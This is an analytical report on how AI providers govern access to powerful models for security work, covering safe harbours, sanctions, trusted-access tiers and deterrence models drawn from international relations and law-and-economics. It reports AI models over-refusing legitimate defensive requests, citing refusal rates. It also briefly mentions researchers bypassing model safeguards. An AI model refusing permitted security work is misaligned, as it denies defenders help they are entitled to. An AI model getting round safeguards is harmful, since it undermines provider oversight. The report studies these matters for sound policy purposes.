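# Safe Harbours for Good-Faith Users and Sanctions for Misuse in Access to Powerful AI Systems

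## What access regimes promise and what they threaten

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the ChatGPT and Claude AI models, set rules for who may use their systems, for what purposes, under what monitoring and with what penalties. The full set of such rules is an access regime. Through it, a provider threatens to penalise people who would use a model to break into computers, commit fraud or hurt someone. The provider also promises, often only implicitly, that it will not act against people who follow the rules. Both the threat and the promise are especially hard to maintain in computer security, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work.

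A dual-use request is one that could serve either defence or attack, so its text alone does not show the purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the post that launched the company's programme for vetted security users, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program misbehave. A defender sends this request to patch the flaws, while an attacker sends the same words with somebody else's code to break in.

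Any rule based only on the text has to treat the two senders alike. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 defenders and ten attackers send the sentence in a week. Refusing it stops the ten attackers but also turns away the 990 defenders, who become false positives (good-faith users or requests wrongly treated as misuse). Answering it helps everyone, including the attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) works within this limit, rating each request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how much the answer would help defence, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the request is. The fourth property is in effect an estimate of the 990. Such scoring can produce a policy that is sensible on average, but it cannot identify the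 ten attackers.

### Good faith, misuse and safe harbours

To do better, a provider has to consider the user as well as the text, and under most regimes the provider then judges whether the user is acting in good faith. In 2022 the United States Department of Justice defined good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to safety research on AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside hackers who report flaws to them, explicitly excludes research done for extortion.

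The Justice Department's definition does not mention the computer owner's consent, but AI providers usually require it. A person can therefore pass one regime's test and fail another's, so good faith below means use for a legitimate purpose, within authorisation and with care to avoid harm, as the regime in question defines it.

Misuse is use that the provider's policy or the law forbids because of its purpose, its lack of authorisation or its likely harm. It doesn't require a bad motive. In a single list, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid malicious cyber activity, "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. An academic who tries, uninvited, to use prompts to bypass a model's safety training so as to publish the weakness could meet the definition that Longpre and colleagues use and still break OpenAI's rules.

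A safe harbour is a stated promise not to punish conduct that meets listed conditions. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds together. A legal safe harbour protects against lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbour protects against account suspension, blocking and similar measures by the provider. A researcher whose work depends on one company's model may well need the technical kind more urgently, because the provider can close an account without going to court.

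Assurance is a broader term than safe harbour. It covers any promise, stated or implied, that someone who complies will not be punished. OpenAI's policies include the sentence "We assume the very best of our users." This is an assurance of a sort, but it is not a safe harbour because it doesn't specify any conduct that is safe from penalty.

### The ladder of sanctions

A sanction is any cost imposed for misuse. Providers have a good many to choose from, and they run roughly in this order of severity:

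1. Refusal. The model declines to help, or a classifier (a separate program that scores text for risk) blocks the answer.
2. Rerouting to a weaker model. After OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its classifiers sent traffic that looked high-risk to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains.
3. Warning. Anthropic warns users when it believes that their prompts violate its Usage Policy. For customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model, warnings depend on how much violating traffic the whole account produces.
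4. Suspension. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business does not label its requests with a separate identifier for each end user, the suspension can fall on the entire organisation.
5. Ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*; the figure covers every kind of violation, not just cyber misuse. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, as it explained in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
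6. Lawsuit. A breach of the usage policy is also a breach of the terms of service, and Longpre and colleagues point out that companies can enforce those by legal action as well as by closing accounts. The image generator Midjourney's 2023 terms warned users whose knowing infringement of intellectual property cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".
7. Referral to the police. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company set out that rule in a post about violence, not hacking.

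The bottom two rungs often affect people whom nobody has accused of anything. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Even so, a run of cybersecurity or biology requests that the automated systems rate as risky can trigger extra checks on every request the account sends to certain GPT-5.6 models, including requests about neither subject. Strictly speaking, a refusal is a sanction only when it responds to misuse, but a defender whose request is refused has no good way to tell whether the refusal is a precaution or a penalty.

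How far a provider escalates a case depends partly on how serious the conduct is and whether the user repeats it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists both among the factors in enforcement, along with legal requirements, and describes a mixture of automated and human review. Once a case reaches the police, a prosecutor decides what to do with it, and no AI company can promise the outcome.

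### Permission, loosened safeguards and promises not to punish

A good-faith user might want three things from a regime: permission, a loosened safeguard, and a promise not to punish. These are easily confused, but having one does not bring the others. Permission means that someone entitled to allow an act has allowed it, such as the owner of a server that a tester wants to attack, or the provider where its own policy would otherwise forbid the use. A loosened safeguard means that the provider's system blocks less. A promise not to punish means that someone who could impose a sanction commits not to.

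Access regimes can loosen a model's restrictions for approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different access levels. The request was for a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, for a published flaw in React, a library for building web pages. Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it. It refused a follow-up request to try the exploit on a live target, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for a smaller group, carried out. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it means the levels to work, not how reliably they do. OpenAI also said that it trained the Cyber preview mainly to be more permissive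 on security tasks and did not intend a significant increase in capability, so the higher levels largely changed which requests the model would carry out.

An engineer may want that proof of concept to check a patch on her own company's server, with the owner's full permission. The standard model still refuses her request, and she may temporarily lose access if her requests pass the threshold for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks occasionally flag legitimate security work.

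A vetted user can be in the reverse position, with a loosened safeguard but no permission. The model will write the exploit, but vetting does not make it lawful to use it on someone else's server without permission. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme for verified cyber defenders, approval does not authorise "activity outside systems you own or are explicitly permitted to test". Loosened safeguards also do not give users immunity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes cyber safeguards for approved security professionals but leaves the Usage Policy fully in force, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

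A promise not to prosecute can also come without any grant of access. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. The announcement does not give researchers the system owner's consent or make AI models answer more of their requests. It also does not prevent civil suits, which the Act allows.

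Some of the confusion probably comes from documents that combine permission with a promise not to punish. HackerOne, for example, urges organisations to state clearly that they consider good-faith security research authorised and will not take legal action over it. Someone used to such statements could easily assume that approval for an AI provider's trusted-access programme also grants both, when it only means that the provider's system will refuse fewer of their requests.

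### What a provider can learn about a user

A trusted access programme loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needs to be surer of the user's identity, the systems under test and the authorisation for the work before it can responsibly widen such access. Providers have six main kinds of evidence, and each leaves some uncertainty.

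| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real, traceable person stands behind the account | What that person intends, and whether someone else has since taken over the account |
| Organisation | A registered body with a security team exists | Which employee is typing, and why |
| Stated purpose | What the user claims; now and then, open malice | Whether the claim is true |
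| Proof of authorisation | The owner of a system has agreed to a test | Whether a given request stays within that test |
| Conduct over time | Patterns that no single message reveals | Motive, since busy defenders and busy attackers can look alike |
| Willingness to be monitored | The user accepts that misuse would leave a record | The plans of someone who expects to escape notice |

A stated purpose is the easiest evidence to supply and to fake, and models seem more likely to refuse when a user offers it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that, among requests from legitimate defensive settings, models refused 21.8% of those that included a claim of authorisation, such as being on the "blue team" (the defending side in a security exercise), and 11.6% of those that did not. People may mention authorisation mostly when they ask for something alarming, which could explain the gap. So the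 researchers also removed the claim from refused prompts while keeping the tasks the same, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses once will sometimes answer on a second try. Even so, the result suggests that an honest user gains nothing by explaining herself in the prompt and may lose by it. Her explanation needs backing from outside the conversation to help her.

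Documents can supply some of that backing. Anthropic may ask applicants to its programme for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and it prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, to a LinkedIn profile. In-house red teams, staff who test their own organisation's systems by attacking them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirms the team's general practice but doesn't show whether each later request falls within an approved test. OpenAI leaves that check to its customers. It warns that trusted access does not set the scope of an engagement, and it advises customers to review each sensitive action an automated workflow proposes against the agreed scope.

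A user's conduct over time can show some of what documents miss. OpenAI says that a message that looks harmless on its own may raise concerns about violence when it is part of a pattern across several conversations. In security work, such patterns can mislead, because malware analysts routinely make requests that look suspicious.

Monitoring makes conduct visible, and agreeing to it is a sign of good faith, since a would-be attacker should have more to lose from it than a defender. The sign is imperfect, because some attackers may agree to monitoring and some defenders may refuse. A security firm, for example, may have confidential client material to protect, so a regime cannot simply treat reluctance to hand over data as a sign of guilt. Anthropic requires data retention from participants by default but makes an exception for organisations that already hold an exemption for certain models.

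### Five questions for every regime

Access regimes differ a great deal in their details, and the same five questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom does the regime protect? It may cover named people who have passed a check, or anyone at all whose conduct meets the conditions. Trusted access works the first way. Longpre and colleagues prefer the second, following earlier proposals for research on social media platforms.
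2. From whom does it protect them? The provider, the owner of the tested system and the public prosecutor can each punish the same act, and each can promise restraint only on its own behalf.
3. On what conditions? Authorisation, care to avoid harm, disclosure of findings and acceptance of monitoring are common ones. Vague conditions weaken the promise, since a user cannot tell beforehand whether she has met them.
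4. Who decides whether the user met them? In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic, in their safe harbours for security research, reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. HackerOne instead refers the two sides of such a dispute to common best practices in security research.
5. What happens after an error? Both OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal, but an appeal may come too late to save a piece of work, and a correction does not always restore what the user lost. When a technical fault in OpenAI's own verification process led it to remove some individual users from Daybreak, OpenAI apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

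## Why a stronger threat can weaken a promise not to punish

OpenAI removed those Daybreak users by accident. A provider can also deliberately punish someone who has followed the rules, for instance because it has grown more cautious or wants to make an example of somebody. A user who expects this has less reason to follow the rules. The same problem arises in disputes between states, though scholars of international relations have written far more about threats than about the promises that go with them.

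The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also believes the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't". If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. In the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling added that the victim has to know what is wanted and may also need assurance about what is not wanted.

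The target's choice fits a short inequality. Let *d* be the chance of punishment for defying the threat, *c* the chance of punishment after complying, *P* the harm that the punishment would do, and *B* what the target gains by defying. Complying pays only if

(*d* − *c*) × *P* > *B*

Suppose that *P* is 100, *B* is 45, *d* is 60% and *c* is 10%. The left side is 50, which is more than *B*, so the target complies. If the threatener then does something that raises *d* to 80% but also raises *c* to 40%, the left side falls to 40 and the target defies, even though the threat has become more believable. If *c* equals *d*, the target will defy however harsh the penalty is.

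### Power and a reputation for restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) explain why a more credible threat might make a promise not to punish less credible. A state with greater military power is more likely to win a war, so it is more willing both to carry out its threat and to make another demand after the target concedes. The target may therefore see today's demand as the first of many and decide that it gains nothing by conceding.

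On their account, a powerful state can offset this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and leaving compliant targets alone. Such a reputation helps in two ways. It is evidence that the state's aims are limited, and it is also a kind of collateral, since a state that expects to make demands of others later would lose something valuable by cheating now. It need not weaken threats, because leniency towards those who complied is no evidence of leniency towards those who refuse. Cebul and colleagues put forward four hypotheses:

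1. The more powerful the challenger, the more credible its threats.
2. The more powerful the challenger, the less credible its assurances.
3. The stronger its reputation for restraint, the more credible its assurances.
4. Targets are less determined to resist a challenger with such a reputation.

They made no prediction about whether power makes targets more or less likely to give way overall, because it pulls in both directions.

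In March 2018 they ran a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 people in the United States. They had registered the design and hypotheses beforehand. Respondents played a policy adviser in an imagined crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands, and threatened to harass US forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused.

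The researchers varied two details at random. Respondents read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over another island chain or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. They then judged how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused the demand, how likely it was to do so if Washington conceded, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table gives the effects in scale points, controlling for party, education, age and other traits.

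| What respondents read | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Will to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, not the US, has military superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam instead of pressing for more | −0.07 (not statistically significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

The results support all four hypotheses. The researchers estimate that a record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. But the effects are modest. The record alone explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people trusted China's assurance.

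Greater Chinese power made respondents more willing to concede, so the experiment also doesn't show that a stronger threat backfires. Power had this effect because it raised belief in the threat about twice as much as it lowered belief in the assurance. The damage to the assurance did push respondents towards resisting, but this was visible only when the researchers separated the two effects. Cebul and colleagues suspect that the balance depends on how much the target already believes the threat. Their median respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for belief in it to grow. If a target is already convinced, extra power might add little to the threat and mostly harm the assurance. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

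Members of the public answering questions about an imaginary crisis are also very different from leaders in a real one. The researchers argue that this makes the test harder for their theory, since ordinary people probably think less than leaders do about an opponent's later moves, and they report similar results for a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. A more serious weakness for this report seems to be that every respondent read either that China had kept its deal or that it had broken it by seeking more. None read about a China with no record, so the experiment can't separate the trust gained by keeping a promise from the trust lost by breaking one.

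### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Political scientist Reid Pauly named this problem the assurance dilemma. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) describes how steps that make a threat more believable can make the matching assurance less believable. His book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) illustrates this with a stick. Someone who throws the stick away can convincingly promise not to use it, but can no longer make much of a threat.

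Pauly asks why anyone would punish a target that has complied. An insincere threatener may have wanted a pretext all along, or may see a chance to hurt a weakened rival. But a sincere threatener may do so too. It may have tied several demands to a single punishment, so that a target that meets one demand is still punished over the others. It may have gathered allies who can punish the target independently, whom Pauly calls "spoilers". Or the target's concession may reveal something that makes the threatener angrier or more suspicious.

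In the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States also objected to Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Sanctions covered all three, so Tehran could give up its nuclear activities and still expect to be punished. According to Pauly, the 2015 agreement became possible after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear demands and sanctions from the rest, legislation had limited Congress's power to block sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against air strikes. Iran entered negotiations only after the Israeli threat had receded, the opposite of what one would expect if threats alone produced concessions.

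Competing explanations include the election of new leaders in both countries and the substantial benefits the deal offered Iran. Pauly also reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. This fits his theory less well, but he points out that the concession was partial and that Iran moved its programme underground and into activities that were easier to deny. The later promise failed in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the agreement and reimposed sanctions.

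Pauly lists Cebul and colleagues among scholars who assume a linear trade-off, in which a threatener can always gain some assurance by giving up some threat. He accepts that relative power works like this, but he thinks a state can also lose assurance suddenly, when it strengthens its threat in a way that loses it control over the punishment. For example, a government that recruits allies to a sanctions campaign makes the sanctions hurt more, but may then be unable to lift them alone. To restore assurance, it has to regain that control, which need not weaken the threat. Softening the threat a little would not help.

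The criticism seems slightly unfair. Cebul and colleagues say that the point at which power becomes harmful is hard to specify, and an experiment with only two levels of power can't show whether the relationship is a straight line or some other shape. Pauly's emphasis has also shifted. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or i'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) argued against a general trade-off and held that the two kinds of credibility do not always move together. The real disagreement is about reputation, which Cebul and colleagues see as the main remedy for a powerful state, while Pauly thinks that other assurances can outweigh a bad record. His evidence is that Iran signed in 2015, four years after the United States had helped to topple Muammar Qaddafi, the Libyan leader who had bargained away his nuclear programme.

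### How far the theory fits AI providers

All this work concerns states, so applying it to AI providers is an inference. The two cases are most clearly alike in their imbalance of power. A provider can close almost any account with little harm to itself, and most users have no way to retaliate. For a vetted defender, whose name and employer the provider knows, the threat of a ban is probably already as believable as it can be. New enforcement powers would then add little deterrence and mostly make her wonder whether the provider will use them against her, which could weaken its promise not to punish good-faith use. The same powers could help deter an anonymous attacker with spare accounts, who has much less to fear from a ban.

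Pauly's reasons for punishing the compliant apply to AI access too. A provider that suspends a whole account over biology requests also cuts off the user's permitted security work, just as the sanctions on Iran covered more than one dispute. System owners and prosecutors are the spoilers, because the provider's promise does not bind them. A researcher who reports that she got round a model's safeguards may be handing over evidence of her own breach, so she is safer staying silent if she thinks the report could change how the provider sees her.

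In other ways the comparison breaks down:

- Users can leave. A state can't move away from a stronger neighbour, but a defender who distrusts one provider can try another, or a model that she runs on her own machines. This limits the provider's power only as far as the alternatives are good enough for her work. It also changes what failure looks like. She is unlikely to respond to a doubtful promise by breaking into computers; she will more likely stop asking for help with sensitive tasks, or go elsewhere, and the provider may never learn why.
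- Contracts exist. No court stands above the United States and Iran, whereas a user can in principle sue over broken terms, if the terms promise her anything definite.
- Providers want customers. Expected fees work as the collateral that Cebul and colleagues describe, because a company that punishes compliant customers loses their business and perhaps that of others who hear about it. The protection is uneven. A bank with thousands of seats has much more of it than a lone researcher, whose subscription is trivial beside the cost of one publicised attack.
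- Most of a provider's threats are meant to deter. They tell users what to leave alone. Schelling thought assurances easier to believe in such cases than where the threatener demands some action, because the threatener is already visibly holding back. A user whose account works normally sees that restraint every day. After a suspension her position is worse, because she must then do what the provider asks and trust it to restore her access.

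Not every user needs an assurance. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, modelled a dispute between two states and found threats widely useful, since they can win a better deal whenever both sides prefer some settlement to war. Assurances were necessary only where war would result without them. Cebul and colleagues object that the model relies on leaders suffering politically at home for breaking public assurances, which some researchers doubt. Even so, the model suggests that a provider's promises matter most to users who would otherwise keep their riskiest legitimate work off the platform, such as a penetration tester, who is paid to attack a client's systems. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails will carry on without any promise.

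### Devices that could make a promise binding

Even an unenforceable promise has some value. Pauly cites laboratory experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players cooperated most when breaking a promise cost them money, but they still cooperated more with unenforceable promises than with no promises. A provider could go further than an unenforceable promise in four ways, each of which would weaken deterrence somewhat.

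The provider could write into its contract that it will not suspend a user for listed conduct, and that it owes compensation if it does. This would deter a provider that expects to break its promise but put little burden on one that means to keep it. A clause that leaves withdrawal to the provider's sole discretion, as Anthropic's does, probably gives a court little to enforce. However, a provider that risks paying damages may wait for better evidence before it acts, which gives a real attacker extra hours or days. It could keep the right to pause access at once and accept liability only for longer suspensions, though even a short pause can hurt a defender in the middle of an incident.

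**An outside adjudicator.** Someone other than the provider could decide whether the user met the conditions. The adjudicator must be independent in practice, and Pauly describes a deal that shows why. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detainees, with Qatar overseeing the money. Iran released the detainees and the funds reached Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. An adjudicator that relies on the provider for its income could be open to the same pressure. An independent one will sometimes reinstate an attacker. It also needs to see the provider's evidence, which may expose detection methods, and its rulings take time.

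The provider could publish narrow conditions that list the protected conduct precisely enough for users to check their own against it. Pauly advises governments to attach a separate punishment to each demand and suggests that sanctions could expire automatically. A provider could likewise withdraw only the capability that a user misused and let suspensions lapse unless it renews them. Milder penalties for minor breaches can even help deter worse ones. Pauly notes that if robbers faced the death penalty, more of them might kill their victims, and a user who expects a permanent ban for a small slip has similarly little reason to stop there. But attackers can read the conditions too. Some will keep their requests just inside the line, though the provider can make this harder by publishing which conduct is safe while keeping its detection thresholds secret. Others will wait for a suspension to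 end. When a new kind of misuse appears that the list permits, the provider must either tolerate it for a while or break its promise.

A **public enforcement record** probably weakens deterrence less than the other devices, because it can show both that violators lose access and that compliant users keep it. The reputation effect in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues depended on respondents knowing how China had treated Vietnam. Users seldom know as much about a provider. Anthropic's count of 11.4 million banned accounts is good evidence that it punishes, but a compliant user can't use it to estimate her own risk of losing access. She would learn more from the number of vetted users who lost access in a year, the share of them who had broken a stated condition, and the number whom the provider later reinstated. The provider would have to keep some details private, since attackers could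 learn what to avoid if they knew exactly what triggered each ban. In a small programme, even totals could identify a customer.

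## When a penalty deters misusers without driving away good-faith users

A defender deciding whether to bring sensitive work to an AI provider weighs the value of access against the chance of losing it by mistake. An attacker makes the same calculation with different numbers. The simple model below, created for this reference with invented figures, shows when a single penalty can deter the attacker without driving away the defender.

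Suppose that a good-faith user gains *vG* from the system and a misuser gains *vM*. The provider punishes them with probabilities *qG* and *qM*. The penalty costs whoever receives it *S*, in the same unit as the gains, say thousands of dollars. A good-faith user stays as long as her gain covers her expected loss, *qG* × *S*. A misuser gives up once his expected loss, *qM* × *S*, reaches his gain. One penalty does both jobs only if

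*vM*/*qM* ≤ *S* ≤ *vG*/*qG*

and such a penalty exists only if

*vM*/*vG* ≤ *qM*/*qG*

If misuse is worth four times as much as proper use, the provider has to be at least four times as likely to punish a misuser as a good-faith user. *S* does not appear in this second condition, so a provider can't meet it by making the penalty harsher or milder.

The lower limit on the penalty comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. A risk-neutral person offends whenever the gain exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment. Becker's formula has no term for people punished by mistake. The upper limit comes from applying the same reasoning to them.

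The table sets *vG* at 10 and *vM* at 40.

| Enforcement | *qM* | *qG* | Lowest penalty that deters misusers | Highest penalty that good-faith users will risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate flags | 30% | 2% | 133 | 500 |
| Careless flags | 30% | 10% | 133 | 100 |
| Careless flags, twice the scrutiny | 60% | 20% | 67 | 50 |
| Careless flags, but stronger evidence before punishment | 20% | 2% | 200 | 500 |

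When flagging is accurate, any penalty from 133 to 500 deters misusers and keeps good-faith users. When flagging is careless, no penalty does both, and penalties between 100 and 133 are the worst because they drive away good-faith users without deterring misusers. No penalty can do both once the false-positive rate exceeds 7.5%.

Doubling the scrutiny doesn't help, because it raises misusers' and good-faith users' chances of being punished alike. Punishing less often and more harshly doesn't help either. Becker showed that when offenders are indifferent to risk, society can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more. But if the careless provider cuts both chances to a tenth, the minimum penalty that deters misusers becomes 1,333, which is still more than the 1,000 that good-faith users will accept. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict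 when punishments are very severe. A human reviewer may well be just as reluctant to impose a permanent ban.

The last row does better because the provider accepts catching fewer misusers in order to avoid most of its mistakes. It then needs a penalty of at least 200, up from 133. The legal scholar Kaplow similarly argues in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that the risk of deterring innocent people can be a reason for very high sanctions, because they allow the authority to require stronger proof. A harsh penalty may therefore put off fewer defenders than a mild one if the provider misapplies it much less often.

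### When no penalty works

A penalty can give everyone the right incentives and still be unfair. In the earlier example of 990 defenders and ten attackers, with accurate flags and a penalty of 200, the ten attackers stay away but the provider still punishes about 20 defenders, so everyone it punishes is innocent. Deterrence alone gives the provider no reason to compensate those 20 people or hear their appeals, so the case for doing so has to rest partly on fairness.

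With careless flags, the provider also has to choose between a penalty below 100, which keeps everyone, including attackers, and one above 133, which drives everyone away. Driving the defenders away loses 990 × 10, or 9,900, in value. Kaplow's measure of social welfare counts an offender's gain as well as the harm he does, so driving everyone away is worthwhile only if each attacker would do more than 1,030 of harm. Most people would probably not count the attackers' gains, which lowers the threshold to 990.

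Real users differ in how much they gain from access, so a harsher regime would drive them away gradually. Kaplow's analysis allows for this. In it, the right strength of evidence depends on how much harm the offence does, how many potential offenders and innocent people are close to changing their minds, how much they would give up, and how common the innocent activity is. It also depends on how quickly mistakes rise as the authority catches more offenders.

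The familiar rule is to punish when guilt is more likely than not, regardless of the amount of harm. The careless flags pick out about 99 defenders and three attackers, so under that rule a flag alone would never justify a penalty, however dangerous the three attackers were. Kaplow concludes that this rule could be best only by chance.

### What a safe harbour changes

Suppose the careless provider now publishes a safe harbour and honours it with probability *c* (unrelated to the *c* in the inequality about states). A share *m* of misuse will pass as good faith. A good-faith user's chance of punishment falls to (1 − *c*)*qG* and a misuser's to (1 − *cm*)*qM*.

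If the provider honours the promise half the time and a fifth of misuse passes as good faith, the good-faith user's chance of being penalised falls from 10% to 5%, while the misuser's falls only from 30% to 27%. Any penalty between 148 and 200 now works, where none did before. Once more than two thirds of misuse passes as good faith, no penalty works. These results are the same whether *c* is low because staff make mistakes or because the provider chooses to break its promise.

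The safe harbour multiplies the ratio *qM*/*qG* by (1 − *cm*)/(1 − *c*), which is greater than 1 whenever *m* is below 1. In theory, a safe harbour therefore helps if it screens out at least some misuse, and a more reliable promise helps more. But the lowest penalty that works also rises, and the provider may not have one that heavy.

The model also gives every misuser the same chance of passing as a good-faith user, which is unrealistic. A safe harbour is weakest against insiders, such as a misuser with a real job at a security firm, who may know that she will pass. Her chance of punishment is then 15%, and deterring her would take a penalty of 267, which is more than good-faith users will risk.

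### When a ban costs attackers less

So far we have assumed that the penalty is equally severe for everyone. Becker pointed out that a prison sentence of a given length costs more to people who could earn more outside, and the severity of a ban also varies from person to person. A defender may lose saved work, tools that her team built around the model, and some standing with her employer, while an attacker who can easily open another account is delayed by only an afternoon.

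Suppose that a misuser loses a quarter as much from a ban as a good-faith user does. Then, even with accurate flags, no ban can deter the misuser without driving away the good-faith user. The misuser has to lose at least 133 to be deterred, so the good-faith user would lose 533 from the same ban, and she will risk no more than 500. The ban works only if the misuser's loss is at least about 27% of hers.

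Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled online communities as players who meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If everyone has to keep the same name, full cooperation can last, because a cheat can expect bad treatment in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The community can respond by distrusting all newcomers until they have proved themselves by cooperating. Friedman and Resnick prove that when a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this. An AI provider could similarly give new accounts fewer capabilities until they build up a record, but this would also restrict honest newcomers because of the attackers' misuse.

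Identity checks address the problem more directly because they let a ban apply to the person rather than to one account. Suppose a check raises the misuser's loss from a ban to half of the good-faith user's. If flags are accurate, a ban now works when the good-faith user's loss from it is between 267 and 500. But if the trouble and loss of privacy from the check reduce her gain from 10 to 8, the upper limit falls to 400, and a narrower range of bans still works. If they reduce it to 5, the upper limit falls to 250, which is below the lower limit, so no ban works. Checks are also less effective against someone who can borrow or buy another person's identity.

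Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which makes new accounts costly but shuts out people who would gain little from the system. In this model, those might be students or hobbyists, who gain less than 10. The other is an identifier that an outside issuer gives each person only once and that doesn't reveal who the person is. The provider could then impose a lasting ban without learning the user's name, but mistaken bans would also last, so the system would need a good way to reverse them. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) returns to this approach as a response to ban evasion and abuse.

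### Why fewer mistakes mean more deterrence

Good-faith users and misusers are sometimes the same people. A penetration tester with a contract to attack one company's servers may be tempted to try the model on another's. She will stick to proper use only if the extra gain from misuse is less than

(*qM* − *qG*) × *S*

This inequality has the same form as the one for threats between states, so the provider can deter misuse more by making fewer mistakes, even if it catches no more misusers.

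Suppose a user would gain 10 from proper use and 40 from misuse, and the penalty is 120. If misuse has a 30% chance of being punished, it is worth 40 − 36, or 4. If the provider wrongly punishes 10% of good-faith users, proper use is worth 10 − 12, or −2, so she chooses misuse. If it wrongly punishes only 2%, proper use is worth 10 − 2.4, or 7.6, so she chooses proper use.

Kaplow derives the same condition. He shows that if this were the only choice that mattered, an authority should maximise the difference between an offender's chance of being punished and an innocent person's. It would keep lowering its standard of evidence until catching one more percentage point of offenders meant punishing one more percentage point of innocent people. This no longer holds once the risk of punishment can deter some innocent people altogether, because their losses then have to be counted separately.

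The economist Ivan Png had corrected an older formula along the same lines. Traditional deterrence theory divides the penalty by the probability of punishment, so a one-in-three chance triples it. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) reports the correction from a 1983 draft by Png. If innocent people may also be punished, the number to divide by is the probability of punishment for the guilty minus the probability for the innocent. For the tester's extra gain of 30, the old formula gives a penalty of 100. The corrected one gives 107 with accurate flags and 150 with careless ones, although in the careless case she would give up both kinds of use before the penalty reached that level. Png's article on judicial error, *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, followed in 1986. According to Kaplow, it adds a further dimension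 of behaviour but doesn't analyse how strong the evidence should be.

### Bright-line rules and vague standards

A safe harbour can describe the conduct it protects with a precise rule or a general standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. For example, "You may test any machine on a list that its owner has signed" is a rule, while "You may test in good faith" is a standard, and the user finds out what it meant when somebody judges her case.

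Calfee and Craswell show that an uncertain standard can make people too careless or too cautious, even if they are indifferent to risk. They may take too little care because they might escape punishment, or too much because each added precaution makes punishment less likely.

In their model, a person chooses how far to go, *x*, and does harm *L*(*x*). *F*(*x*) is the chance that the legal limit turns out to lie below *x*, in which case the person pays for all the harm. At the socially best level, *x\**, people hold back too much if

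*F*′(*x\**) × *L*(*x\**) > [1 − *F*(*x\**)] × *L*′(*x\**)

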